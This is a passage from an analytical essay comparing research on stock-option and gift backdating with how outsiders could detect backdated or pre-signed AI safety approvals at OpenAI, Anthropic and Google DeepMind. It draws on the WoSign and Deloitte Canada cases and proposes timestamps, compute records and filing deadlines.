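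In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (2025), researchers summarizing their own study report that the inverted V in share prices around gift dates disappeared after the change. They attribute the old pattern to backdating. If Avci and colleagues are right that inside information mattered more, a deadline that only prevented false dates should have left much of the pattern in place. Prompt reports may also have discouraged donors who knew of bad news, because journalists and the SEC would see the gift before the price fell. Lawyers' advice changed too. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Concerns With Delayed Reporting of ‘Bona Fide’ Gifts* (2023) told insiders that if the recipient might sell, they should consider giving shares only when they held no inside information or under a trading plan made in advance.

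*Insider Reporting of Gifts* (2026), a newer study by business professors at the University of Cincinnati and Penn State, links the gift deadline to research spending. It compares companies whose insiders had often given shares on unusually high-priced days with other companies, and finds that the first group cut research and development significantly after the reform. It isn't obvious why a lost tax advantage for insiders would reduce a company's research. Insiders at companies with volatile shares have more high-priced days to choose from, and those companies' research budgets may have changed for other reasons.

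### Spring-loading after the two-day rule

The 2002 rule left spring-loading of options possible. Heron and Lie had looked for it only in the first few days after each filing, but *The Returns to Spring-loading* (Sen, 2008) followed share prices for 50 trading days after the SEC received each report.

Sen studied grants to chief executives, presidents and chairmen from August 29, 2002 to October 2007. Shares beat the market by 1.79 percent in the 50 days after unexpected grants and by 0.56 percent after expected grants, which fell within 15 days of a grant date in the previous year. Both results were statistically significant. When an unexpected grant came in the month before an earnings announcement, the gain was about 3 percent in 30 days.

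The smaller gain after expected grants fits Aboody and Kasznik's view that executives manage the news around fixed grant dates. However, the 15-day window on either side also left some room to choose the date.

Investors seem not to have noticed. Share prices hardly reacted to the filings and rose only when the good news arrived. Sen calculated that someone who bought shares after each unexpected grant became public could have earned 1.1 percent a month more than the market model predicted. After the Journal's March 2006 article, the average 50-day gain fell from 2.35 percent to 0.32 percent.

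Sen concluded that spring-loading had been a form of hidden pay, because companies gave it up once investors were watching. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, had defended the practice in July 2006. He argued that a board expecting good news could give executives the same value with fewer options, which might be in the shareholders' interest. That benefit would not have depended on secrecy, so the drop in spring-loading after March 2006 counts against his defense as a general explanation. Atkins's defense also assumed that the board knew the news. In 1968, a federal appeals court had ruled that executives of the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur broke insider trading law by accepting options while hiding a mineral find from the board.

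*Stock Option Grants* (2020) concludes instead that opportunistic timing continued for executives, though not for directors. It reports abnormal returns of 6 percent in the 30 days after executives' grants before the 2002 act, 2.4 percent between the act and the SEC's new pay disclosure rules in 2006, and 1.2 percent after those rules. Executives with lower total pay also received better-timed grants, which suggests that boards knew about the timing and accepted it as part of the pay package. The returns are measured from the grant date rather than the filing date, so late or misdated forms could account for some of the remaining 1.2 percent.

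The 2006 rules required companies to disclose any practice of coordinating grants with news. The 2022 amendments also require them to describe their policies on the timing of option grants. Companies must list in a table certain awards made close to the release of important news, starting four business days before the filing that contains it, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Restrictive Amendments to Rule 10b5-1*. The data must be machine-readable, which should make them easier to study. But in Sen's sample the gains built up over about ten weeks, so a company could grant options a month before good news without having to list them.

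### Dates of exercise

Executives also had some control over when they exercised their options. An executive who exercises and keeps the shares generally pays income tax on the gap between the market price and the exercise price, so a low market price saves tax. One who hands shares back to the company to cover the cost gets more credit per share when the market price is high.

In a 2007 working paper that Sen summarizes, Cicero separated exercises into those followed by a same-day sale, those in which shares went back to the company, and those in which the executive kept all the shares. He found price patterns consistent with both backdating and timing in all three groups. Sen found that exercises in the last group tended to come before good news even when measured from the filing date. These exercises remained well timed after March 2006, while the gains after unexpected grants nearly vanished,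 so executives had not lost their ability to anticipate news.

### What a filing deadline can fix

The two-day reporting deadline seems to have curbed false dates for gifts as well as options, at least where people meet it. It does not prevent people from timing a gift or grant based on what they know.

The 2022 reform also tightened the rules on 10b5-1 plans, which insiders set up in advance to buy or sell shares and can use as a defense against insider-trading charges. Insiders now have to wait before trading under a new plan, and the SEC restricted plans that cover a single trade. Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates they adopted their plans. Before the reform, sales made soon after adoption and sales under single-trade plans had earned substantial abnormal returns. The reform closed both loopholes,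 but executives' abnormal returns did not decline.

Insiders also still cancel planned trades before the share price rises, according to the researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They suggest that disclosure is too slow to deter this, because companies report cancellations only in their next quarterly or annual filing. Faster reporting might discourage some of it, as it seems to have done with gifts, but the form would give only the cancellation date. Proving a bad motive would still take dated evidence of what the insider knew that day.

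## AI safety approvals and the dates outsiders can check

Researchers could test option grants because each one had an official date that they could look up or work out. Safety approvals at AI developers are harder to test. A safety approval is a recorded decision by named people that the company may train a model further, let its staff use it or release it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published rules for these decisions, but neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's commits the company to publishing the date anyone signs an approval.

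Suppose a developer finishes testing a model on April 15, its chief executive signs the approval on April 17, and the company releases the model on April 20. Outsiders see only the release date. They would see the same date if she had pre-signed the approval on April 10, before the test results were in, or if she had forgotten to sign until April 22 and backdated the approval to April 17.

Whether an early signature breaks a promise depends on what the company had said it would do before signing.

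### OpenAI: reports first, then a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research itself. In each area OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. For a model that might reach either level, the approval goes through these steps:

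1. Staff run a set of automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has reached a level. It can ask for deeper testing first, for example by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the remaining risk.
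4. The group recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger ones.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that its board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the committee does not have to approve a release beforehand. So no signature from OpenAI's board fixes the date of an approval the way the last director's signature did at Comverse.

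The advisory group also has less power than the list of steps suggests. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair. Either can also decide without the group's participation, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster". A release decision made before the group's recommendation therefore doesn't break the framework by itself, but it would be a pre-signed approval if it were recorded as based on a recommendation that did not yet exist.

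A Safeguards Report dated months before the model it covers may be legitimate. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, and its framework exempts a release if an existing Safeguards Report already deals with its risks. Test results older than the released version of a model need more explanation, since training after the tests can add capabilities they didn't cover.

OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research in sealed-off computer systems, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, so it goes through at least two reviews, and the one that lets employees start using it need not lead to any public event. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" look at these decisions, so the group doesn't necessarily see all of them.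 The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks are acceptable. More changes are likely, because OpenAI was already preparing another version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It does not promise to publish the dates of the tests or of the decision. Internally, it documents the reports sent to its advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Investigators would probably start with those internal records.

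### Anthropic: a report on all models at once

Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the Risk Report the main document, covering all publicly released models and the riskiest internal ones. Company experts write a draft and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide on any resulting development or release plans. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

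The board and the trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. The coverage date resembles the "as of" date on Comverse's consent forms, but Anthropic has told readers that it can differ from the publication date.

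Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and release decisions. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of that model. For internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. For example, if staff begin using a model on April 1 and Anthropic reaches that conclusion on May 15, the analysis is due by June 14, 74 days after first use. Outsiders would not know either of the earlier dates unless Anthropic disclosed them.

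The next Risk Report has to explain how Anthropic decided to use such a model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable given new information. Reviewing the decision openly is an honest alternative to backdating because nobody has to present a later judgment as an earlier one, but the review's reliability depends on the records people made at the time.

Anthropic also accepts that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. This is reasonable for a young science, but it makes "before the evidence was complete" hard to define. No one can prove that an approval was signed too early unless it names the evidence it relies on or the company listed the required evidence in advance.

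Anthropic must commission an external review if a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request one. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report by then, so the review comes after their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust see the report, which would at least place the reviews before any board vote.

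About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer could compare approval dates with release dates, so this is the closest thing to an audit of approval dates in either company's rules. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result. At least 200 employees must also receive the complete Risk Report. That is many more potential witnesses than Comverse had, though people who read a finished report may not know when anyone signed it.

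In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days later than its rules allowed, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had improved the tests and posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Nobody falsified a date, and three days is trivial, but the case shows that outsiders usually rely on the company to tell them when testing ended.

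Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The May 26 version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so approvals dated May 25 and May 27 could face different standards. A company would have a motive to backdate an approval if the older standard were easier to meet. Outsiders can check when each version took effect, because Anthropic publishes it on or before that day, but this doesn't let them check the date of an approval.

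### Google DeepMind: a safety case before release

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated April 17, 2026. It is the fourth version since May 2024 in the dated list on the company's website. The company's procedure centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards.

When it announced version 2.0 in February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it would write a safety case for a model that had reached such a level, and that general release would follow only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviewed and approved the case. This order is stricter than OpenAI's, because nobody in the description can go ahead without the reviewers' approval. But it leaves a gap, since a company can give a model to selected customers before general release. With version 3.0 that September, Google DeepMind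 (2025) described reviews before "external launches", which seems to close the gap. It also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research.

Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, so this forum may also review safety cases. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the Substack newsletter *Frontier Risk* described the latest version as an improvement but found the new governance section "thin" and criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The framework requires a safety case only after the company itself concludes that a model has reached a critical level, so without that conclusion there may be no safety case whose date outsiders could check.

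### What an outsider can see

Developers often publish a new model with a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The table lists the card's publication date and other dates that would help to reconstruct an approval.

| Event | Is the date public? |
|---|---|
| End of the developer's testing | only if the developer gives it |
| Report to the internal safety group, and the group's recommendation | normally not |
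| Signature of the final approval | normally not |
| First internal use | normally not |
| Release | yes |
| System card or Risk Report | yes, the date of publication |
| Outside evaluator's report | yes if someone publishes it, though the tests may have ended much earlier |
| New version of the developer's safety rules | yes |

Most public dates come at the end of the process, so they show the latest that an earlier step could have happened. In *Path to Astra*, a post dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI must have reached that conclusion by then, but the post's date does not show how much earlier.

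The date of such a conclusion matters because, under the 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards that level required. A developer that put off the decision could keep training under looser rules, a delay that resembles the forward-dating of options. OpenAI's conduct in the summer is evidence against such a delay. It had already said that Astra might reach the Critical level, and by August 18 it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training, while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported.

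### Legal duties that come with a date

Laws on advanced AI now require developers to produce safety documents, much as securities law required filings on option grants. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and with the code of practice for general-purpose AI that supports the EU's AI Act. The framework is the company's own account of its duties, and others might interpret the same laws more strictly.

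For each model the rules cover, OpenAI writes a report on the risks it assessed and the safeguards it adopted. This is called a Safety and Security Model Report under the EU code and a transparency report in California. The company also publishes details in a system card or another report when the model launches. Publication at launch shows that the company had written some account of its testing by that date, but not that the account existed when someone approved the launch.

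OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This document is the closest in the process to the approval itself. A reliably dated copy would show whether the reasons existed before the release.

After release, OpenAI must reassess a model and update the model report if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. For its most capable models, it checks every six months whether an update is needed. No update is needed if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. An outsider who sees no update for a year therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI checked twice and found nothing to change, or never checked.

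The table sets these time limits beside Anthropic's voluntary ones.

| Action | Time allowed | Clock starts with | Can outsiders see the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | the previous Risk Report | yes |
| Anthropic's analysis of a riskier internal model | 30 days | Anthropic's conclusion that the model is riskier | no |
| OpenAI's check on whether to update a model report | 6 months | the previous check | no, unless it led to an update |
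| OpenAI's public record of changes to its governance framework | 30 days | the change | only if the record dates the change |
| OpenAI's review of that framework | 12 months | the day the law or code took effect, then the last review | the first start date only |

In several rows, outsiders can't see when the time limit started. Form 4 at least made the grant date public, so a grant date long before the filing showed that the form was late. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's 30-day limit this way unless the analysis gives the date of the company's conclusion, which the policy doesn't require. The smallest useful change would be to print that date and the date of first internal use at the top of the analysis.

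The public record is thinnest for internal use. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models it has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around the controls on it. Staff can therefore work with a new model for weeks before the company publishes anything about it. If the safety review for that stage carried a false date, the employees who had been using the model at the time would be best placed to notice.

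## Testing AI safety approvals for backdating and advance signing

Finance researchers could detect option backdating from outside the companies because they had official dates for thousands of grants and share prices that the people signing the papers could not rewrite, and because there was a motive to choose dates when the price was low. Safety approvals meet only some of these conditions.

| What the tests needed | Option grants | Safety approvals |
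|---|---|---|
| A claimed date | in an SEC filing, or inferred from the expiration date | normally only in the developer's files |
| An outside series | the daily share price | none so far |
| A motive that predicts a direction | a date when the price was low | a date before the release, or before stricter rules took effect |
| Many events | 39,888 grants in Heron and Lie's estimate | a few releases a year at each developer |

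The motive is the easiest of the four to find. In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, reprinted from The New York Times. Two years earlier, OpenAI had reportedly squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week and invited staff to the launch party before the tests began (The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, citing The Washington Post). Neither report claims that anyone signed early or wrote a false date, but people have a reason to do both if a company sets the release date before it has the evidence.

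This motive leads to a less specific prediction than the option motive did. An option granted at $20 was worth more than one granted at $22, so the most profitable false date was the day with the lowest stock price. An approval only has to be dated before the release to be on time, so any earlier date serves equally well. False approval dates should therefore fall before the release, but no particular day should stand out.

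### Substitutes for the share price

A substitute has to come from someone other than the signers, and it has to establish when testing ended and when the model was first used, since an honest approval falls between the two.

Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, so the companies that supply it hold one such record. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these providers verify how much computing a customer uses and for what kind of work, such as training a model or running it for large numbers of users. If a company claimed to have approved a release on April 17 and launched it afterwards, a provider's record of heavy public use from April 14 would contradict that claim. Safety tests would be harder for the provider to recognize because they can look like ordinary use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable proof of which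 chips trained a model, and for how long, as an unsolved problem. Google supplies its own computing, so its records would not come from an outsider.

Chips could also produce the record themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for training runs and for the use of finished models. A developer could combine them to prove that it had not done something, such as carry out a training run above a certain size. The receipts could also expose a pre-signed approval. If none from the weeks before the signature matched the tests that the approval cites, the tests had not happened yet. Both uses would work only if the receipts covered all of the developer's chips.

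Outside evaluators know when they received a model and when they finished testing it. The US government sometimes knows these dates for its own reviews too. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra. But neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A court or an auditor might obtain the dates, but the public can't.

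The date customers first got access may be the hardest to falsify, because many separate companies hold evidence of it in their e-mails, invoices and software logs. An honest approval must have existed by that date, but the date doesn't show when testing ended, so it would need to be combined with the evaluators' dates.

None of these series moves at random as share prices did. That randomness let Lie and later researchers calculate how often an honest date would look lucky. A customer's first log-in is a fixed date, so it can show that a claimed order of events is impossible but not that a date is suspiciously good.

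### The traces each fault would leave

Take the example from the previous section, with invented dates: testing ends on April 15, and the company releases the model on April 20.

| What happened | Date on the approval | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed on April 17 after the tests | April 17 | the file and the messages about it date from April 17 |
| Backdated: signed on April 22 | April 17 | someone created or sent the file on April 22, when customers already had the model |
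| Pre-signed: signed on April 10 | April 10 | tests that the approval relies on ran until April 15 |
| Pre-signed, then given a later date | April 17 | the signed file is a week older than its stated date |

A backdated approval leaves traces in the file that are later than its stated date. A pre-signed approval is signed before its evidence exists, which anyone can see by comparing the two dates if both are true. The case in the last row is harder to detect because the stated dates are in the right order and only the file reveals the problem.

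An early signature is honest if the document is labeled as a conditional approval. For example, an executive might sign a statement on April 10 that the release can go ahead if no test result exceeds a stated limit, and a colleague might confirm on April 15 that none did.

File traces can also mislead. Copying a file to a new system may reset its creation date, and correcting a typing error changes the date of the last edit. An investigator therefore needs to know the normal gap between the stated date and the file trace. A case from internet security shows how to measure it.

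### Certificates from a Sunday in December

Websites prove their identity to browsers with digital certificates issued by companies called certificate authorities. Many certificates once relied on SHA-1, a signing method that had become insecure, so the industry banned new SHA-1 certificates from January 1, 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated on or after that day. But the issuer chooses the date, so a certificate made in 2016 and dated December 2015 would still work.

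In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, examined the SHA-1 certificates of the Chinese certificate authority WoSign. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes 62 of them dated December 20, 2015, a Sunday. WoSign's other certificates of the same type were nearly all issued during office hours on working days, with fewer at lunchtime, but the times on the 62 were spread over all 24 hours.

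Six of the 62 also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a public logging system, that were 10 to 28 days later than the dates on the certificates. Mozilla checked all 898 WoSign certificates with such timestamps and found that, apart from these six, the gap was never more than 51 hours and usually less than three. The order of entries in WoSign's log also suggested backdating. Mozilla noted in its list of WoSign's failings that the dates ran roughly in sequence up to December 31, followed by 64 certificates all dated December 20.

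One customer, the Australian payments company Tyro, also had a motive for backdating. A Tyro certificate dated December 20 first appeared in the public log on June 8, 2016, one day after the company's old certificate had expired.

WoSign at first conceded only eight of the certificates and blamed delays and a software bug for the discrepancy in the six. Its representatives kept denying the backdating until Mozilla had collected enough data to prove it (Mozilla, *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, 2016). The company eventually admitted to 64.

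This investigation needed only a few dozen events and no market price because it had a log outside WoSign's control and hundreds of ordinary certificates that showed what a normal gap looked like. A developer's approvals could leave similar traces if its software numbers every approval in sequence. An approval numbered 57 and dated a week before number 56 would need an explanation. So would a signature at three in the morning from someone who never works at night, though a launch week produces a few legitimate ones.

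### Deloitte Canada's computer clocks

Audit sign-offs resemble safety approvals more closely than option grants do, and some auditors at Deloitte's Canadian firm backdated theirs. Auditors record their checks in working papers, which the preparer and the reviewer each sign and date. Until November 2016, the firm's software let them choose the date. After an update, the software took the date from the auditor's own computer, and some auditors set their computer clocks back before signing.

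The *Settlement Agreement* between Deloitte and CPA Ontario, the province's accounting regulator, records 930 backdated sign-offs in 39 audits between November 2016 and May 2018. More than half were made after the audit report but dated before it. The date of the audit report is therefore comparable to the release date for a safety approval.

Staff at the firm's head office had foreseen that auditors might change their clocks, according to the *Order* (2021) of the Canadian Public Accountability Board (CPAB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. The staff considered telling auditors not to do this, but decided not to because they believed that the firm could neither prevent nor detect it systematically, and feared that a warning would spread the idea.

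Backdating at Deloitte Canada often began with a program meant to keep the workpapers in order, which flagged missing sign-offs and papers whose reviewer seemed to have signed before the preparer. A member of the audit team would run it and then tell colleagues to fill the gaps with earlier dates. Some auditors deleted sign-offs and replaced them so that the reviewer's came second, as the US audit regulator found in an order quoted in Going Concern's *Deloitte Canada Fined $350,000 By the PCAOB For Fudging Audit Workpapers*. An AI developer that checked the order of its own approval dates before closing a file could easily get the same result, because the check would show staff which dates to change. The check is safer if it is run by someone who receives the records after they can no longer be altered.

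Two partners learned of the practice in early 2017 and told their own teams to stop, but took it no further. Another partner, rather than any data analysis, alerted senior staff in February 2018. Outside lawyers then investigated for more than a year. The computers' event logs recorded clock changes but went back six months at most, so most of the cases came from a search of about 83,000 e-mails. That search could not find anyone who had changed a clock without writing about it, and CPA Ontario concluded that nobody could determine the full extent of the backdating. Deloitte reported 25 accountants and students in Ontario, while CPA Ontario's own investigators found 35.

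If an AI developer kept its computer logs for only six months, a yearly outside check like Anthropic's would have no logs for half the year's approvals.

The auditors explained that they had been trying to record when they had done the work. Deloitte accepted this and concluded that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way." The explanation is plausible for some of them, but the regulator's investigators found that many of the chosen dates were not the day the auditor had finished the work. Canadian standards expected anyone who signed late to use the actual signing date and note when the work was done, and some auditors admitted that they had backdated to avoid the inconvenience. The same rule would suit a safety approval that an executive forgot to sign.

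In September 2021 the Canadian board censured Deloitte and charged it C$100,000 in costs, and the US regulator fined it US$350,000. Deloitte neither admitted nor denied their findings. Two years later it admitted breaches of the professional code to the Ontario regulator and paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs (CPA Ontario, 2023).

### Who would open the files

Nearly all the evidence in the Deloitte case came from inside the firm, and a test of safety approvals would also need access to evidence inside the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep, secure access to information that developers don't publish. It adds that developers today can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments.

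An expected inspection can prompt backdating. At Hay & Watson, a small Vancouver firm, the managing partner and his colleagues altered and backdated working papers months after the deadline for completing the file and shortly before an inspection, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions Canadian firm over noncooperation with inspections*. An auditor who received a copy of the approval records in April can therefore detect later changes that an auditor who first asks for them in June could miss.

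Few developers had promised audits of this kind by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found almost no role for internal audit in the published frameworks. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50 percent, for a sentence that places its framework under the company's general audit procedures. OpenAI promised outside tests of its safeguards and security, but no audit of whether it followed its own framework, which is the kind that would reveal a false approval date.

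### How many approvals a statistical test would need

Without inside access, researchers would have to fall back on averages, as they did with options. The standard error of the option estimate is about 1/√*n* for *n* grants. If the same formula held for approvals, it would give these results:

| Approvals | Standard error (percentage points) | Share that must be false to stand two standard errors above zero |
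|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 58% |
| 20 | 22 | 45% |
| 100 | 10 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6% |

If a developer falsified a third of 20 approvals, the estimate would probably not stand out from chance. Even 20 is a lot of approvals for one developer. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models in three and a half years (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*). OpenAI may have approved other releases in that time, but at Robinson's rate a developer would need almost 300 years to reach 1,000 approvals.

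The formula also needs something that honest dates would split evenly, as the returns before and after a grant did. One candidate is the day a developer changes its safety rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer tightens its rules on May 26 and that 20 approvals are dated within two weeks of that day, 14 before it and 6 after. If honest approvals were equally likely to fall on either side, the estimated share of manipulated ones would be 1 − 2 × 6/20, or 40 percent. But chance alone would put 6 or fewer of the 20 after the change about 6 percent of the time, so even this split would be weak evidence.

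A worse problem is that everyone at the developer would know the rules were about to change, whereas no compensation committee knew in advance which day would be the low of the month. Staff might honestly hurry to finish before May 26, which would produce the same split even if every date were correct.

Including approvals of training runs and internal use could enlarge the sample, since developers probably start far more training runs than they release models. Counting OpenAI's reviews for both internal use and release would turn Robinson's 12 launches into 24 approvals, but this would reduce the standard error only to 20 points. Reaching 1,000 approvals would mean counting every approved run, every version that staff may use, or every signed report that feeds into a decision.

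Such approvals wouldn't be independent. If a committee approves 1,000 items at 50 meetings and backdates them a meeting at a time, the sample behaves more like 50 events, with a standard error of 14 points. Deloitte's 930 sign-offs came from only 39 audits. Large approvals are also a greater concern than small ones. Option manipulation was more common where there was more to gain, and by the same logic a thousand routine approvals could be dated correctly while the one for a major release was false. A low average would therefore be weak evidence that the major approval was honest.

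A small number of approvals is much less of a limit for an auditor who can check each date against the files. Suppose that such a check never misses a false date and finds none in 20 approvals chosen at random. If 14 percent of the developer's approvals had false dates, this result would occur only about 5 percent of the time, so the true share is probably lower. A test based on averages could detect very little with 20 approvals. The auditor can also prove that a single approval is false without examining any others, as Mozilla did for each of the six timestamped certificates.

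### What a trusted timestamp proves

Deloitte's update failed because the date came from a clock that the signer controlled. An outside timestamping service removes that weakness. The developer's software computes a short fingerprint of the signed approval and sends it to the service, which returns the fingerprint with the current time and its own digital signature. The approval stays secret. According to the standard for such services, *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), the result supports proof that the document existed before a particular time.

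A timestamp proves only that a document existed by the stamped date. This stops backdating, because nobody can get an April 17 timestamp on April 22. But an executive can sign on April 10, wait a week, and get a genuine April 17 timestamp for a pre-signed approval. Proving that a document is no older than a certain day requires including something in it that nobody could have known sooner, such as that day's closing share prices. The fingerprint of the final test results would be better, because it also ties the approval to its evidence.

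A developer could still timestamp two documents, one approving the release and one refusing it, and later produce whichever suited it. Numbering the timestamps and disclosing all of them would prevent this. The timestamping service also has to be independent, because the standard allows an organization to run its own, and a developer that did so would control the clock.

### A short filing deadline

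Governments could require developers to file each approval, or only its fingerprint, within two business days of signing. The option rule cut the estimated share of manipulated grants by more than half, but companies took years to comply. Heron and Lie found that 66 percent of grants were filed on time in the last four months of 2002 and 87 percent in 2005. They also thought that people might manipulate the dates of many other transactions reported with a delay.

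A two-day filing limit alone would still allow some backdating. In the example, the release was on Monday, April 20, 2026. A developer that signed and filed on Wednesday, April 22, could date the approval April 20 and still meet the limit. The rule should therefore also require filing before release, whose date outsiders can see.

Neither deadline would stop an executive from signing an approval before the tests are finished, because filing early breaks no limit. To prevent that, the filing would have to list the fingerprint and finishing time of each test the approval relies on. A form filed on April 10 could not contain the fingerprint of results that did not exist until April 15, so the executive would have to leave those tests out, and an auditor could then ask why.

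A fingerprint takes seconds to make and discloses nothing. Enforcement is harder, as it was with late option filings. Because Mozilla controlled Firefox, it had a stronger sanction than the SEC used against late filers. It stopped trusting new WoSign certificates dated after October 21, 2016, and threatened to remove the company's existing ones permanently if it found more backdating. Mozilla needed the threat because WoSign still chose the dates on its certificates and could have backdated new ones to avoid the cutoff.

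AI developers have no counterpart to the browser, but a computing provider might come close. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that, before supplying computing for a large training run, a provider could demand proof that the developer had notified the government of the run. A provider could also ask for the receipt for a filed approval. But some providers have invested heavily in the developers they would be policing, so a regulator would have to check the providers too.

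### Honest dates on a thin review

A developer could meet all these requirements and still approve a model after reading two pages. If the reports about GPT-4o are accurate, its tests took a week, which some of the safety staff thought far too short, even though every date in its file may be correct. "We basically failed at the process," one of them told The Washington Post. Robinson writes that AI companies need to change their culture as well as their rules. thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees and argues that determined people can game any rule. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

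An accurate signing time can show that an executive signed a long report twenty minutes after receiving it, although, as the objection says, it can't measure how carefully they read it. Backdating removes that evidence. At Deloitte, nobody could establish afterward when the auditors had done or reviewed the work, so nobody could say whether they had rushed it.

If auditors began to judge approvals by that gap, companies would let reports sit for three days before signing them. Auditors would learn more from what happened in between, such as a question from the advisory group, a repeated test, or a postponed release. These events are also harder to invent afterward. A repeated test, for example, would have to appear in the computing provider's records.
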